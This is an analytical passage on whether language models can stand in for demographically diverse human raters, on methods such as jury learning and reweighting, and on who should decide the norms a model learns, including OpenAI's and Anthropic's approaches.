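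Without a profile, most models matched white raters better than Black or Asian raters, and matched people with college degrees best. They matched men and women about equally well. Among instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests, as chatbots are), the average gap in how closely they matched white and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to about a fifth of the ratings being one step further from Black raters' answers than from white raters'.

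Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, looked for a similar pattern across world regions, using four small models and the offensiveness ratings that Davani and colleagues collected in 21 countries. They measured how badly a model's predictions fitted each person's ratings. They then built a profile of the model from its "ghost predictions", the labels it chose that no human rater had chosen, and calculated which people were closest to it. If closeness were unrelated to group, about 25% of each group would be in the closest quarter.

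When the model's profile came from any of three other datasets, the figure was 28 to 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and 21 to 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. Lai and colleagues consider this a robust misalignment because all four models gave nearly the same figures. But every model was compared with the same people, so their agreement is weak evidence that new people would show the pattern. The sub-Saharan group had 169 members, and a group that size would often differ from 25% by three or four points by chance. When the profile came from Davani and colleagues' own comments, the pattern mostly disappeared, and only one of the four models was closest to the women from Oceania.

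What closeness means here is also unclear, because the model's profile comes entirely from cases where it disagreed with everyone. The people closest to the model could be those whose ratings it predicts badly. The default towards white, college-educated Americans is better established.

### What a profile changes

Adding a profile could in principle correct this default, but among Occhipinti and colleagues' 12 instruction-tuned models, it improved the match for five, worsened it for five and left two unchanged. The effect averaged close to zero but varied by group. For offensiveness ratings, telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074, and telling it to answer as a Black woman lowered its match with Black women by 0.087.

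The effect of a profile depended largely on how the model rated without one. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more the model's agreement with human raters fell (the correlation was −0.93). On politeness, raising the ratings tended to improve agreement (+0.75), because without a profile the models rated the emails too low, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for people. The white profile raised the models' politeness ratings by about 0.05, which brought them closer to white raters' ratings, even though white raters' average was almost the same as everyone else's. Any profile that raised the ratings by that much would have helped.

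Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the direction in which a profile shifts ratings is not reliably tied to the group it names. Their politeness results support this well, since only five of 11 profiles shifted ratings the way the group differed. The offensiveness results are less clear. Black raters gave scores 0.052 above the overall average, and the Black profile raised instruction-tuned models' scores by 0.080, which is too much but in the right direction. A model can therefore capture something about how a group differs and still end up further from that group's ratings, if its own were already too high.

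Profiles worked better with base models, improving 10 of 11. This is not much use to a developer, because the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher without profiles, and the most a profile improved any base model was 0.044.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested whether more detailed profiles help by trying every combination of the demographic attributes in five datasets, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. It mostly measured agreement with human ratings by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In about half of the 25 pairings of model and task, no combination beat leaving the profile out. Where a profile did help, the best one usually had one to three attributes, and the full set was never best.

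Telling the model Mistral a rater's LGBTQ status and politics raised its kappa for toxicity from 0.276 to 0.323, but telling Llama a rater's race lowered its kappa for politeness from 0.349 to 0.252. The attributes that best predicted people's ratings did not reliably help the models, so a developer can't choose a profile just by finding out which attributes matter to people.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to long profiles. The toxicity data had eight attributes, which form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, so the best set of three had many more chances to do well by luck. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because there are 70 sets of four, and no model did best with one of those on toxicity.

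All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, but larger models don't seem to make better use of a profile. Occhipinti and colleagues found that larger models matched people better overall, but the benefit from a profile was unrelated to size (a correlation of 0.016). *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on offensiveness and politeness. The table shows GPT-5.2's average error, in percentage points, in estimating the mean rating of three age groups.

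| Task | No profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Offensiveness | 20.1 | 19.7 |

Adding a profile made almost no difference. For people aged 50 or over, the offensiveness error was 27.9 points without a profile and 28.4 with one. Mehrotra and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, which should have contained each group's true average at least 90% of the time. With a profile, the intervals for offensiveness contained it 13% of the time on average, and never for people aged 35 to 49. The intervals for politeness contained it 93% of the time, so a developer who tested only politeness would have been badly misled about offensiveness.

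### Estimating an average is easier

The best results in favour of simulation come from asking a model to estimate a group's views rather than play one of its members. Amin and colleagues asked several GPT models what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, and compared their answers with people's guesses. They used 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the group in question. A single answer from a model was more accurate than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. It was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct judgments.

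This result is useful because many real datasets have no more raters per item than that, but it is not a very high standard. When opinion is divided, five people's answers typically miss the group's true rate by about 20 percentage points. An estimate that rough can't show a ten-point difference between groups on a single item, unless the model makes nearly the same error for both groups.

More simulated women would hardly improve it. If a model's answers are off by *b* on average, vary around that average with variance *V*, and have a correlation *γ* between their errors, the expected squared error of *k* averaged answers is

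*b*² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V* / *k*

Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows. If *b* is 0.2, *V* is 0.01 and *γ* is zero, the typical error is 22 points with one answer and 20 with a hundred. Combining different models can cancel some of their biases, but Amin and colleagues found that this helped only modestly and that a mixture often did worse than the best single model. Letting models reason at length before answering often made the estimates worse, apparently because the models applied a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

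Amin and colleagues expect simulation to work best for broad groups and small budgets. On the DICES conversations, one model's error rose as groups became more specific and was generally higher for less common racial groups. Some of this increase may be because the groups in DICES are small, which makes their averages noisy. But human guessers were significantly better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's judgments of each comment differed. Developers therefore have the least reason to trust simulations of the groups that are hardest to recruit, and checking those simulations would require recruiting those groups anyway.

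### Training a model to simulate people

Further training on real people's answers can make a simulation more accurate. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that training on many groups' answers to opinion polls reduced the distance between predicted and actual answers by 32 to 46%, compared with the best alternatives. The improvement carried over to groups and surveys the models hadn't seen. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found a similar benefit for countries in the World Values Survey, an international poll, including countries left out of training. But even the best models were far from perfect, and all of them predicted smaller differences between countries than the survey found. A developer who used these models to choose a crowd would probably underestimate how much the choice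 of country matters.

Training on individual raters' labels was less successful at predicting new people's ratings. *Beyond Demographics* trained Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, such as judging offensiveness and sentiment. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions of that person's other ratings, but giving it an arbitrary ID number for the rater improved them much more. Neither noticeably improved predictions for people who were not in the training data.

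The ID result also explains why demographics seemed to help at first. Nearly all of the benefit was for people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, so a description such as "Asian, 60 to 64, a man, a graduate degree" identified a single person. The model had learned that person's habits rather than what people with those characteristics have in common. A model trained this way can extend the judgments of people a developer has already hired to new examples, but it can't supply the views of a group the developer never recruited. Jury learning also works by extending the judgments of existing raters.

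The survey results don't contradict this, because a group's average is easier to predict than one person's rating. Survey respondents also state their opinions directly, and a model trained on their answers may not be able to predict how the same people would rate an image tagger's labels.

### Changing the mix of a simulated crowd

A developer can assign simulated raters any mix of profiles, such as half women and half men, or equal numbers from 20 countries. If one model produces all the judgments, changing the mix shows how that model's answers vary with the profile, which may be quite different from how real people's judgments vary. The table uses Occhipinti and colleagues' figures to compare the two directly. It shows how much the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, would change if one group completely replaced another. The simulated figures are for instruction-tuned models.

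| Change in the crowd | Task | Real raters | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black instead of white | Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.106 |
| Black instead of white | Politeness | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| Black instead of white | Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Women instead of men | Offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Women instead of men | Politeness | −0.004 | −0.011 |
| Women instead of men | Intimacy | +0.029 | +0.014 |

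The simulation nearly matches the racial difference in real raters' intimacy ratings, but it exaggerates the racial difference in offensiveness ratings by half and reverses the one in politeness ratings. It also produces a gender difference in offensiveness ratings that real raters barely show. A developer who added simulated women to make a comment filter more representative would make the filter stricter because of the model's stereotype of women.

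Simulated raters may also agree too much. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, had Llama 2, a model from 2023, play the six people who had labelled tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Three were Muslims or immigrants, and three were researchers with a Western background. Agreement among the real raters was 0.35, on a scale like kappa's. Among the simulated raters, it was 0.58 with the model's answers at their most random and 0.81 with no randomness.

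In a second dataset, about abusive messages to chatbots, seven of the eight real raters most resembled the same simulated rater, a white British woman, and six of the eight simulated raters were not the closest match for any real rater. Newer models can produce more varied answers, as GPT-5.4 did when Alexander and colleagues had it answer as people from different groups, but variety is useful only if it matches the ways real people differ.

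Mehrotra and colleagues suggest using a small human crowd to correct the model. In its simplest form, the method estimates a group's average rating as

the model's average over all items + the average of (person's rating − model's rating) over the items that people also rated

If a model overrates offensiveness by the same amount everywhere, the second term removes the error. With 200 human ratings for a set of 1,000, the average error for offensiveness fell to 3.9 points, compared with 14 to 20 for GPT-5.2 alone. The researchers also tried collecting more of the human ratings from the groups the model predicted worst. This reduced the error for people aged 50 or over only slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 points, and raised the average error across age groups to 6.0.

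The method estimates a group's average over a set of items, so it doesn't give developers the corrected label for each item that they would need to train a classifier. It also still requires recruiting people from every group of interest. The main results don't include the error from averaging the 200 human ratings alone, so it is hard to tell how much the simulated raters contributed.

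## Whose judgments should shape a model, and who should decide?

A developer can measure how much the verdict on "good-looking" depends on the crowd and still not know which crowd to recruit. If one group rejects the tag in hiring and another accepts it, someone has to decide how much each group's answer should count. The main candidates for shaping the model's norms are a representative sample of the public, the system's users, the people it most affects, experts, a deliberative assembly, and the developer itself, working from a published document.

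### A sample of the public

A widely used model affects almost everyone, so it seems unfair to give some people's judgments more weight just because they do small jobs online. Kirk and colleagues found that the raters for early language models were overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. Among other remedies, they suggest sampling raters who better represent the relevant population.

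Somebody first has to choose that population. A sample of the world's adults would be about 4% American, while a sample of the applicants a hiring tool will screen might be entirely American.

Even when a sample represents the public perfectly, a majority vote can override the minority. If a tag harms only 5% of the public and nobody else minds it, the vote will allow it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that political systems guard against this with devices such as a second legislative chamber. A classifier trained on majority votes has no such protection.

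Giving the minority a few seats may not help much. Suppose that 90% of a minority and 30% of everyone else would reject a tag, and that a panel of twelve bars it if at least seven members reject it. The panel would bar the tag 4% of the time with no minority members, 13% with two and 70% with six. Two members are enough for the developer to advertise a diverse panel, but they rarely affect the verdict. A developer can check for such tokenism by counting how many decisions would change if the minority members left.

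### Users and the people most affected

The case for asking users is that standards differ between communities. Leibo and colleagues observe that what suits a comedy forum may not suit a company's technical support forum. They also doubt that the members of a society share a deep objective that a model could learn. They think people live together because they have ways of settling conflicts, and that aligning a model may involve one group imposing its values on others. Letting each community set the standard for its own software reduces that imposition.

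This works well for a forum, where the people who choose the filter also read the comments, but badly for hiring. Recruiters use the hiring tool, while most of the consequences fall on applicants, who never chose it and may not know it exists.

That is a reason to give more weight to the people a system affects most. They have the most at stake, and they may also know more. For example, Gordon and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ people may be better informed than the general population about transphobic comments. But the people with the most at stake are not always the ones who know the most. Applicants have a great deal at stake in how a hiring tool describes them, but a recruiter probably knows more about what happens to an application once it is tagged.

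It can also be unclear who is affected. The tag "good-looking" may help attractive applicants at the expense of others, so a crowd of applicants includes people with opposing interests. The large studies of offensiveness also found that members of an affected group often disagree, so a handful of them can't speak for the rest.

### Experts and assemblies

Experts can foresee consequences that other raters can't. When doctors disagree about a scan, for example, Gordon and colleagues note that a developer may want to give more weight to those with particular training. For the hiring tool, an employment lawyer might know that courts have treated remarks about looks as evidence of sex discrimination. Such knowledge helps with descriptive questions about what the law is or what a tag leads to. It is less clear that a lawyer's opinion about what recruiters *ought* to see should outweigh an applicant's.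 When the safety experts in the DICES study labelled chatbot conversations "unsafe" and the crowd labelled them "safe", no further fact about the conversations could have shown which standard was right.

An assembly can acquire some of this knowledge. Its members hear evidence, listen to one another's reasons and have time to change their minds, whereas a crowdworker may spend a few seconds on each item. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a similar, OpenAI-funded process in which 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, considered divisive topics such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks for advice about abortion. The institute aimed to identify the participants' "wisest" moral intuitions and compile them into a structure for training a model. It reports that the process helped to bridge disagreements, but it was assessing its own method.

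Deliberation has drawbacks besides its expense. Discussion can push a group towards a more extreme position, which Gordon and colleagues mention as a known problem with real juries. Whoever sets the agenda also strongly influences the result. Letting the public help set the agenda is one way to reduce that influence, and a speech in the records of PDIS, a Taiwanese government office, mentions an online forum where 1,000 Americans had done so. An assembly can't label 100,000 comments, so it is better suited to writing principles or choosing which raters a developer should hire.

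### Should people vote on discrimination?

All of these proposals let some group decide what is acceptable, but some norms arguably shouldn't depend on any group's approval. Rights against discrimination exist largely to protect people from majorities. If 60% of a representative sample thought that a hiring tool should rank men above women, most people who believe in such rights would say that the majority was wrong rather than look for a better sample.

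Kirk and colleagues suggest drawing on human rights law and staying close to existing legal systems. Lawyers and judges have long experience of turning abstract values into decisions, and laws usually have more democratic backing than surveys. Kirk and colleagues also argue that it is dangerous for small independent groups to make value judgments with broad effects on society. That argument applies equally whether a company or a crowd of 50 people on Mechanical Turk makes the judgments.

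The law can't settle everything, because it differs between countries and many anti-discrimination laws cover traits such as race and sex but don't mention looks. Even people who accept the same right may disagree about what violates it. Kirk and colleagues make this point about the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless", which hardly anyone objects to because everyone can interpret them differently. Most raters would presumably agree that a hiring tool shouldn't discriminate, but disagree about whether selecting "good-looking" people counts as discrimination. So a developer that doesn't let any crowd overrule the right may still need a crowd, or a court, to help interpret it.

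### Choosing a jury

Most datasets make the choice of raters for the developer, because someone else has already collected the labels. Jury learning is a way to choose again without hiring anyone new. Gordon and colleagues demonstrated it on 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4, and the 17,280 raters had also stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The method works as follows:

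1. The developer trains a model to predict how each rater in the dataset would rate a new comment. The model uses the text, the groups the rater belongs to and the rater's own earlier ratings.
2. The developer states the composition of a jury, such as six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any kind.
3. For each new comment, the software draws 100 juries at random from the raters who fit that description.
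4. It predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. (For a yes-or-no question, it takes a majority vote.)
5. The final verdict is the median of the 100 juries' results. In this study, a median of at least 1, or "slightly toxic", counted as toxic.

Taking the median stops a few badly predicted jurors from deciding the outcome, though it can't correct an error that affects most of them. The spread of the 100 results also shows whether the verdict depends partly on which members of each group were drawn, as it does when 85 juries find a comment toxic and 15 don't.

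The first step, predicting individual ratings, is the hardest. On comments outside the training data, jury learning's predictions missed individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. A version given only the raters' groups missed by 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that people's own habits matter more than their demographics. The standard classifier was also much worse at predicting the ratings of Black raters (1.12) than those of Asian raters (0.83), and jury learning nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62).

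The software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In an invented example, women rate a comment 1.2 on average and men rate it 0.7. A jury of six women and six men averages 0.95, so the comment stays up. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to 0.99, and replacing two raises it to 1.03, so the comment is removed. A moderator who learns that changing two jurors would reverse the verdict may want to read the comment themselves.

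Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord, to find out what juries people would choose. Each moderator saw sample comments and chose the gender, race and politics of twelve jurors for an imaginary social media site. The researchers analysed only 16 of the juries because two moderators had misunderstood the option "Other".

The moderators' juries were very different from the original pool of raters, which was 74% white. Their share of non-white members was 2.9 times as large, at about nine seats in twelve, and their share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity, fairness or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Many seem to have given each category a similar number of seats, regardless of how many people belong to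 it. This gives members of small groups far more influence per person than anyone else, and the resulting jury is neither a representative sample nor a panel of the site's likely users.

On average, these juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of the test comments. The comments whose verdicts changed tended to be more divisive. Two random raters disagreed about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

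Gordon and colleagues attribute the changes to the juries' greater diversity, but the comparison doesn't show that, because jury learning differs from the standard classifier in how it makes predictions as well as in whose judgments it reflects. Some decisions would probably have changed even if the moderators had chosen a jury that was 74% white, so the 13.6% is best read as the effect of adopting the whole system. A better test would be to run jury learning twice, once with the original mix of raters and once with the moderators' juries, and count the decisions that differ.

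Jury learning also leaves open the question of who should decide, because someone has to choose the jury. The 18 moderators were all under 35, and 12 were white. Other moderators, or the people whose comments they remove, might have chosen different juries. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to select racist jurors, or that a platform could blame an unpopular decision on the jury, and they argue that the organisation remains responsible either way. They propose that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that outsiders can challenge it, much as both sides in a United States court can argue about who sits on a jury.

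### Reweighting the crowd

There is a simpler way to change a crowd's composition after the fact, which is to count some people's answers more than others'. Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether a hiring tool should reject the tag "good-looking". Eighty come from group A and 20 from group B, and the developer wants the groups to count equally. Each person's weight is the share that the group should have divided by the share it does have:

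weight for A = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

weight for B = 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

Suppose group A makes up 80% of raters and group B makes up 20%, and that 80% of group A and 30% of group B reject the tag. The unweighted rejection rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. If the developer trains on averages, the label falls by 15 points. A majority vote would bar the tag either way, because both rates are above 50%. In preference tuning, the developer can multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the rater's weight, which has a similar effect on the reward model.

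The price is precision, because the result now depends heavily on 20 people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64

The weighted result is about as reliable as one from 64 equally weighted people, so its margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points instead of 10. More extreme weights make the result much less reliable. If only two of the 100 people came from group B, each would need a weight of 25, and the result would be about as reliable as one from eight equally weighted people. Either of those two could move the result by 25 points by changing their mind.

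If nobody came from group B, weighting wouldn't work because there would be no answers to weight. The developer would have to assume what group B thinks, perhaps by using simulated raters. Jury learning can't supply an absent group either. In the study with moderators, the researchers had to drop an average of 4% of the jury seats because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of characteristics.

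A group can also be missing without anyone noticing. If a survey requires people to read English, weighting its Brazilian participants' answers to match Brazil's share of the world's population makes the totals look right, but the survey still excludes the majority of Brazilians, who don't read English.

Developers who weight a sample must also choose what mix of groups to aim for. If group A makes up 80% of the public, the unweighted sample was already representative, and weighting the groups 50/50 gives each member of group B four times as much say as a member of group A. A developer might want this because group B is more affected, but should then state that reason.

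### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's attempt to consult the public about its Model Spec, the document setting out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions might reasonably differ, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking.

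The participants ranked the replies without reading the Model Spec, and GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's models, ranked the same replies according to it. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, and that another model might read the document differently. An average can also hide a group that disagrees. If a tenth of participants had agreed with the ranking only half of the time and everyone else 83% of the time, the average would still have been about 80%.

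OpenAI then turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In one version of the process, a researcher read people's explanations and wrote the proposals, while in the other a reasoning model did most of this work. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. The reviewers considered risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as a permissive rule allowing large-scale political manipulation.

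OpenAI asked the public for advice but made the decisions itself. It focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements for future research. It was less willing to change the rules with the most authority, and didn't ask participants whether they supported the final proposals. A sceptic could call this tokenism, because a company that runs such a process can pick the suggestions it already likes. OpenAI's best defence is that it reported which kinds of proposals it had rejected and released the participants' answers, so outsiders can at least check how it used them.

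*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used the same participants' views about what a good reply should contain. For each prompt, people rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Removing unusable criteria left about 15,000 for 986 prompts. The researchers released a full set and a "core" set, which keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They say the core set often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

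One prompt came from a manager who thought that women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full set, the ratings were against helping him, even within the law. They were in favour of both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, which a reply can't easily combine. The core set contains neither criterion. Under its criteria, the model should warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of having women in leadership, and not encourage men-only job adverts. Someone who read only the core set wouldn't know that the participants' criteria had conflicted over whether to condemn him.

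The scoring rule for the full set gives some individuals a surprising amount of influence. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people gave a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that someone wrote personally is rated only by its author, so a single rating of 10 also gives it a weight of 10. If half of the raters gave a criterion 8 and the other half gave it −8, its weight would be zero, the same as if nobody cared about it.

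Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched about 75% of the comparisons in the crowd's combined ranking. The criteria are therefore a decent summary of what this crowd wanted, but only a rough guide to any one member's preferences.

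OpenAI uses the survey to inform the Model Spec, but its staff write the text. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and people from many departments approve the final version. The Spec separates hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, from defaults, which users and the developers of other products can change. OpenAI says it imposes hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it considers them necessary. A user who wants blunter feedback on an essay can therefore ask for it, but a job applicant has no say when a recruiter tells the model to comment on applicants' looks.

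Anthropic relies even more openly on its own judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have, and call the document the final authority on Anthropic's vision for them. The listed authors include Anthropic staff and several Claude models, and external reviewers are thanked in the acknowledgements. Anthropic says that the constitution reflects its current thinking and is no doubt flawed in many ways. Researchers had earlier tuned a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans helped to write, but this document presents the company's own vision. According to an analysis in Lawfare, it is still an open question which outsiders may help to shape it.

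The main argument for letting a developer decide through a published document is accountability. OpenAI argues that readers can tell from its document whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended, and that written rules force the company to make any change explicit. Nobody can check a model's behaviour against the unstated preferences of several hundred crowdworkers. But people can criticise a published rule without being able to change it, and the worry about small groups making decisions for everyone applies equally to a company's staff.

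A published document also doesn't remove raters from training. Fortune (2026) describes Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, as an alternative to relying *solely* on human feedback. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) says that reward models trained on millions of human judgments "quietly shape" what the company's models learn and can absorb biases from the labelling. To know whose norms a model has learned, a reader therefore needs to know about its raters as well as its published document.

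### What an audit should disclose

Only nine of the 50 language-model papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed documented their raters well, for example with a demographic breakdown. Most neither described their raters nor discussed how they might have biased the results.

The information needed to audit an image tagger would fit on a page. The table shows what it might look like for the invented survey of 100 people.

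| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Adults on Prolific who read English, paid $15 an hour. Twelve others failed attention checks, nine from group A and three from group B. |
| Shares | Group A gave 80% of the judgments and group B 20%. Each person judged the tag once. |
| Question wording | "Should a hiring tool show this tag to a recruiter?" Yes or no, with no option for "unsure". |
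| Aggregation | Weighted so that the groups count equally, then a majority vote. |
| Results by group | Rejected by 80% of group A (margin of error 9 points) and 30% of group B (20 points). |

The results by group are the most useful part, because readers can use them to apply their own view of whose judgments should count. In the audit, 55% rejected the tag, so the verdict was that it is unacceptable. Someone who plans to use the tagger in a country where group A makes up 30% of the population can calculate that about 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45% would reject it there, which reverses the verdict. The margins of error show that this conclusion is uncertain, since it depends mostly on 20 people. Hitzig and colleagues also recommend reporting results under different weightings or for different subgroups when people's preferences are split.

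The other entries help readers judge whether the gap between the groups reflects their norms or something else, such as the wording or the exclusions. An auditor should also list any crowds it consulted and then left out, so that a vendor can't quietly search for a favourable one.

For training data, Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching a pseudonymous ID to each judgment and describing the raters' backgrounds as far as privacy allows. With the IDs, researchers can see whether a few people supplied most of the data and correct for repeated judgments by the same person. According to OpenAI's *Public input on model behavior*, the CoVal release includes a file about individual raters, which could make such checks easier.

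Privacy limits how far this can go. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could link a rater's characteristics to other records and discover, for example, the rater's sexual orientation. The risk is greatest for people with rare combinations of characteristics, whose views an overall average is also most likely to hide. An auditor could publish results only for groups above a minimum size, say 20 people, and name the groups left out, so readers know whose judgments are missing.
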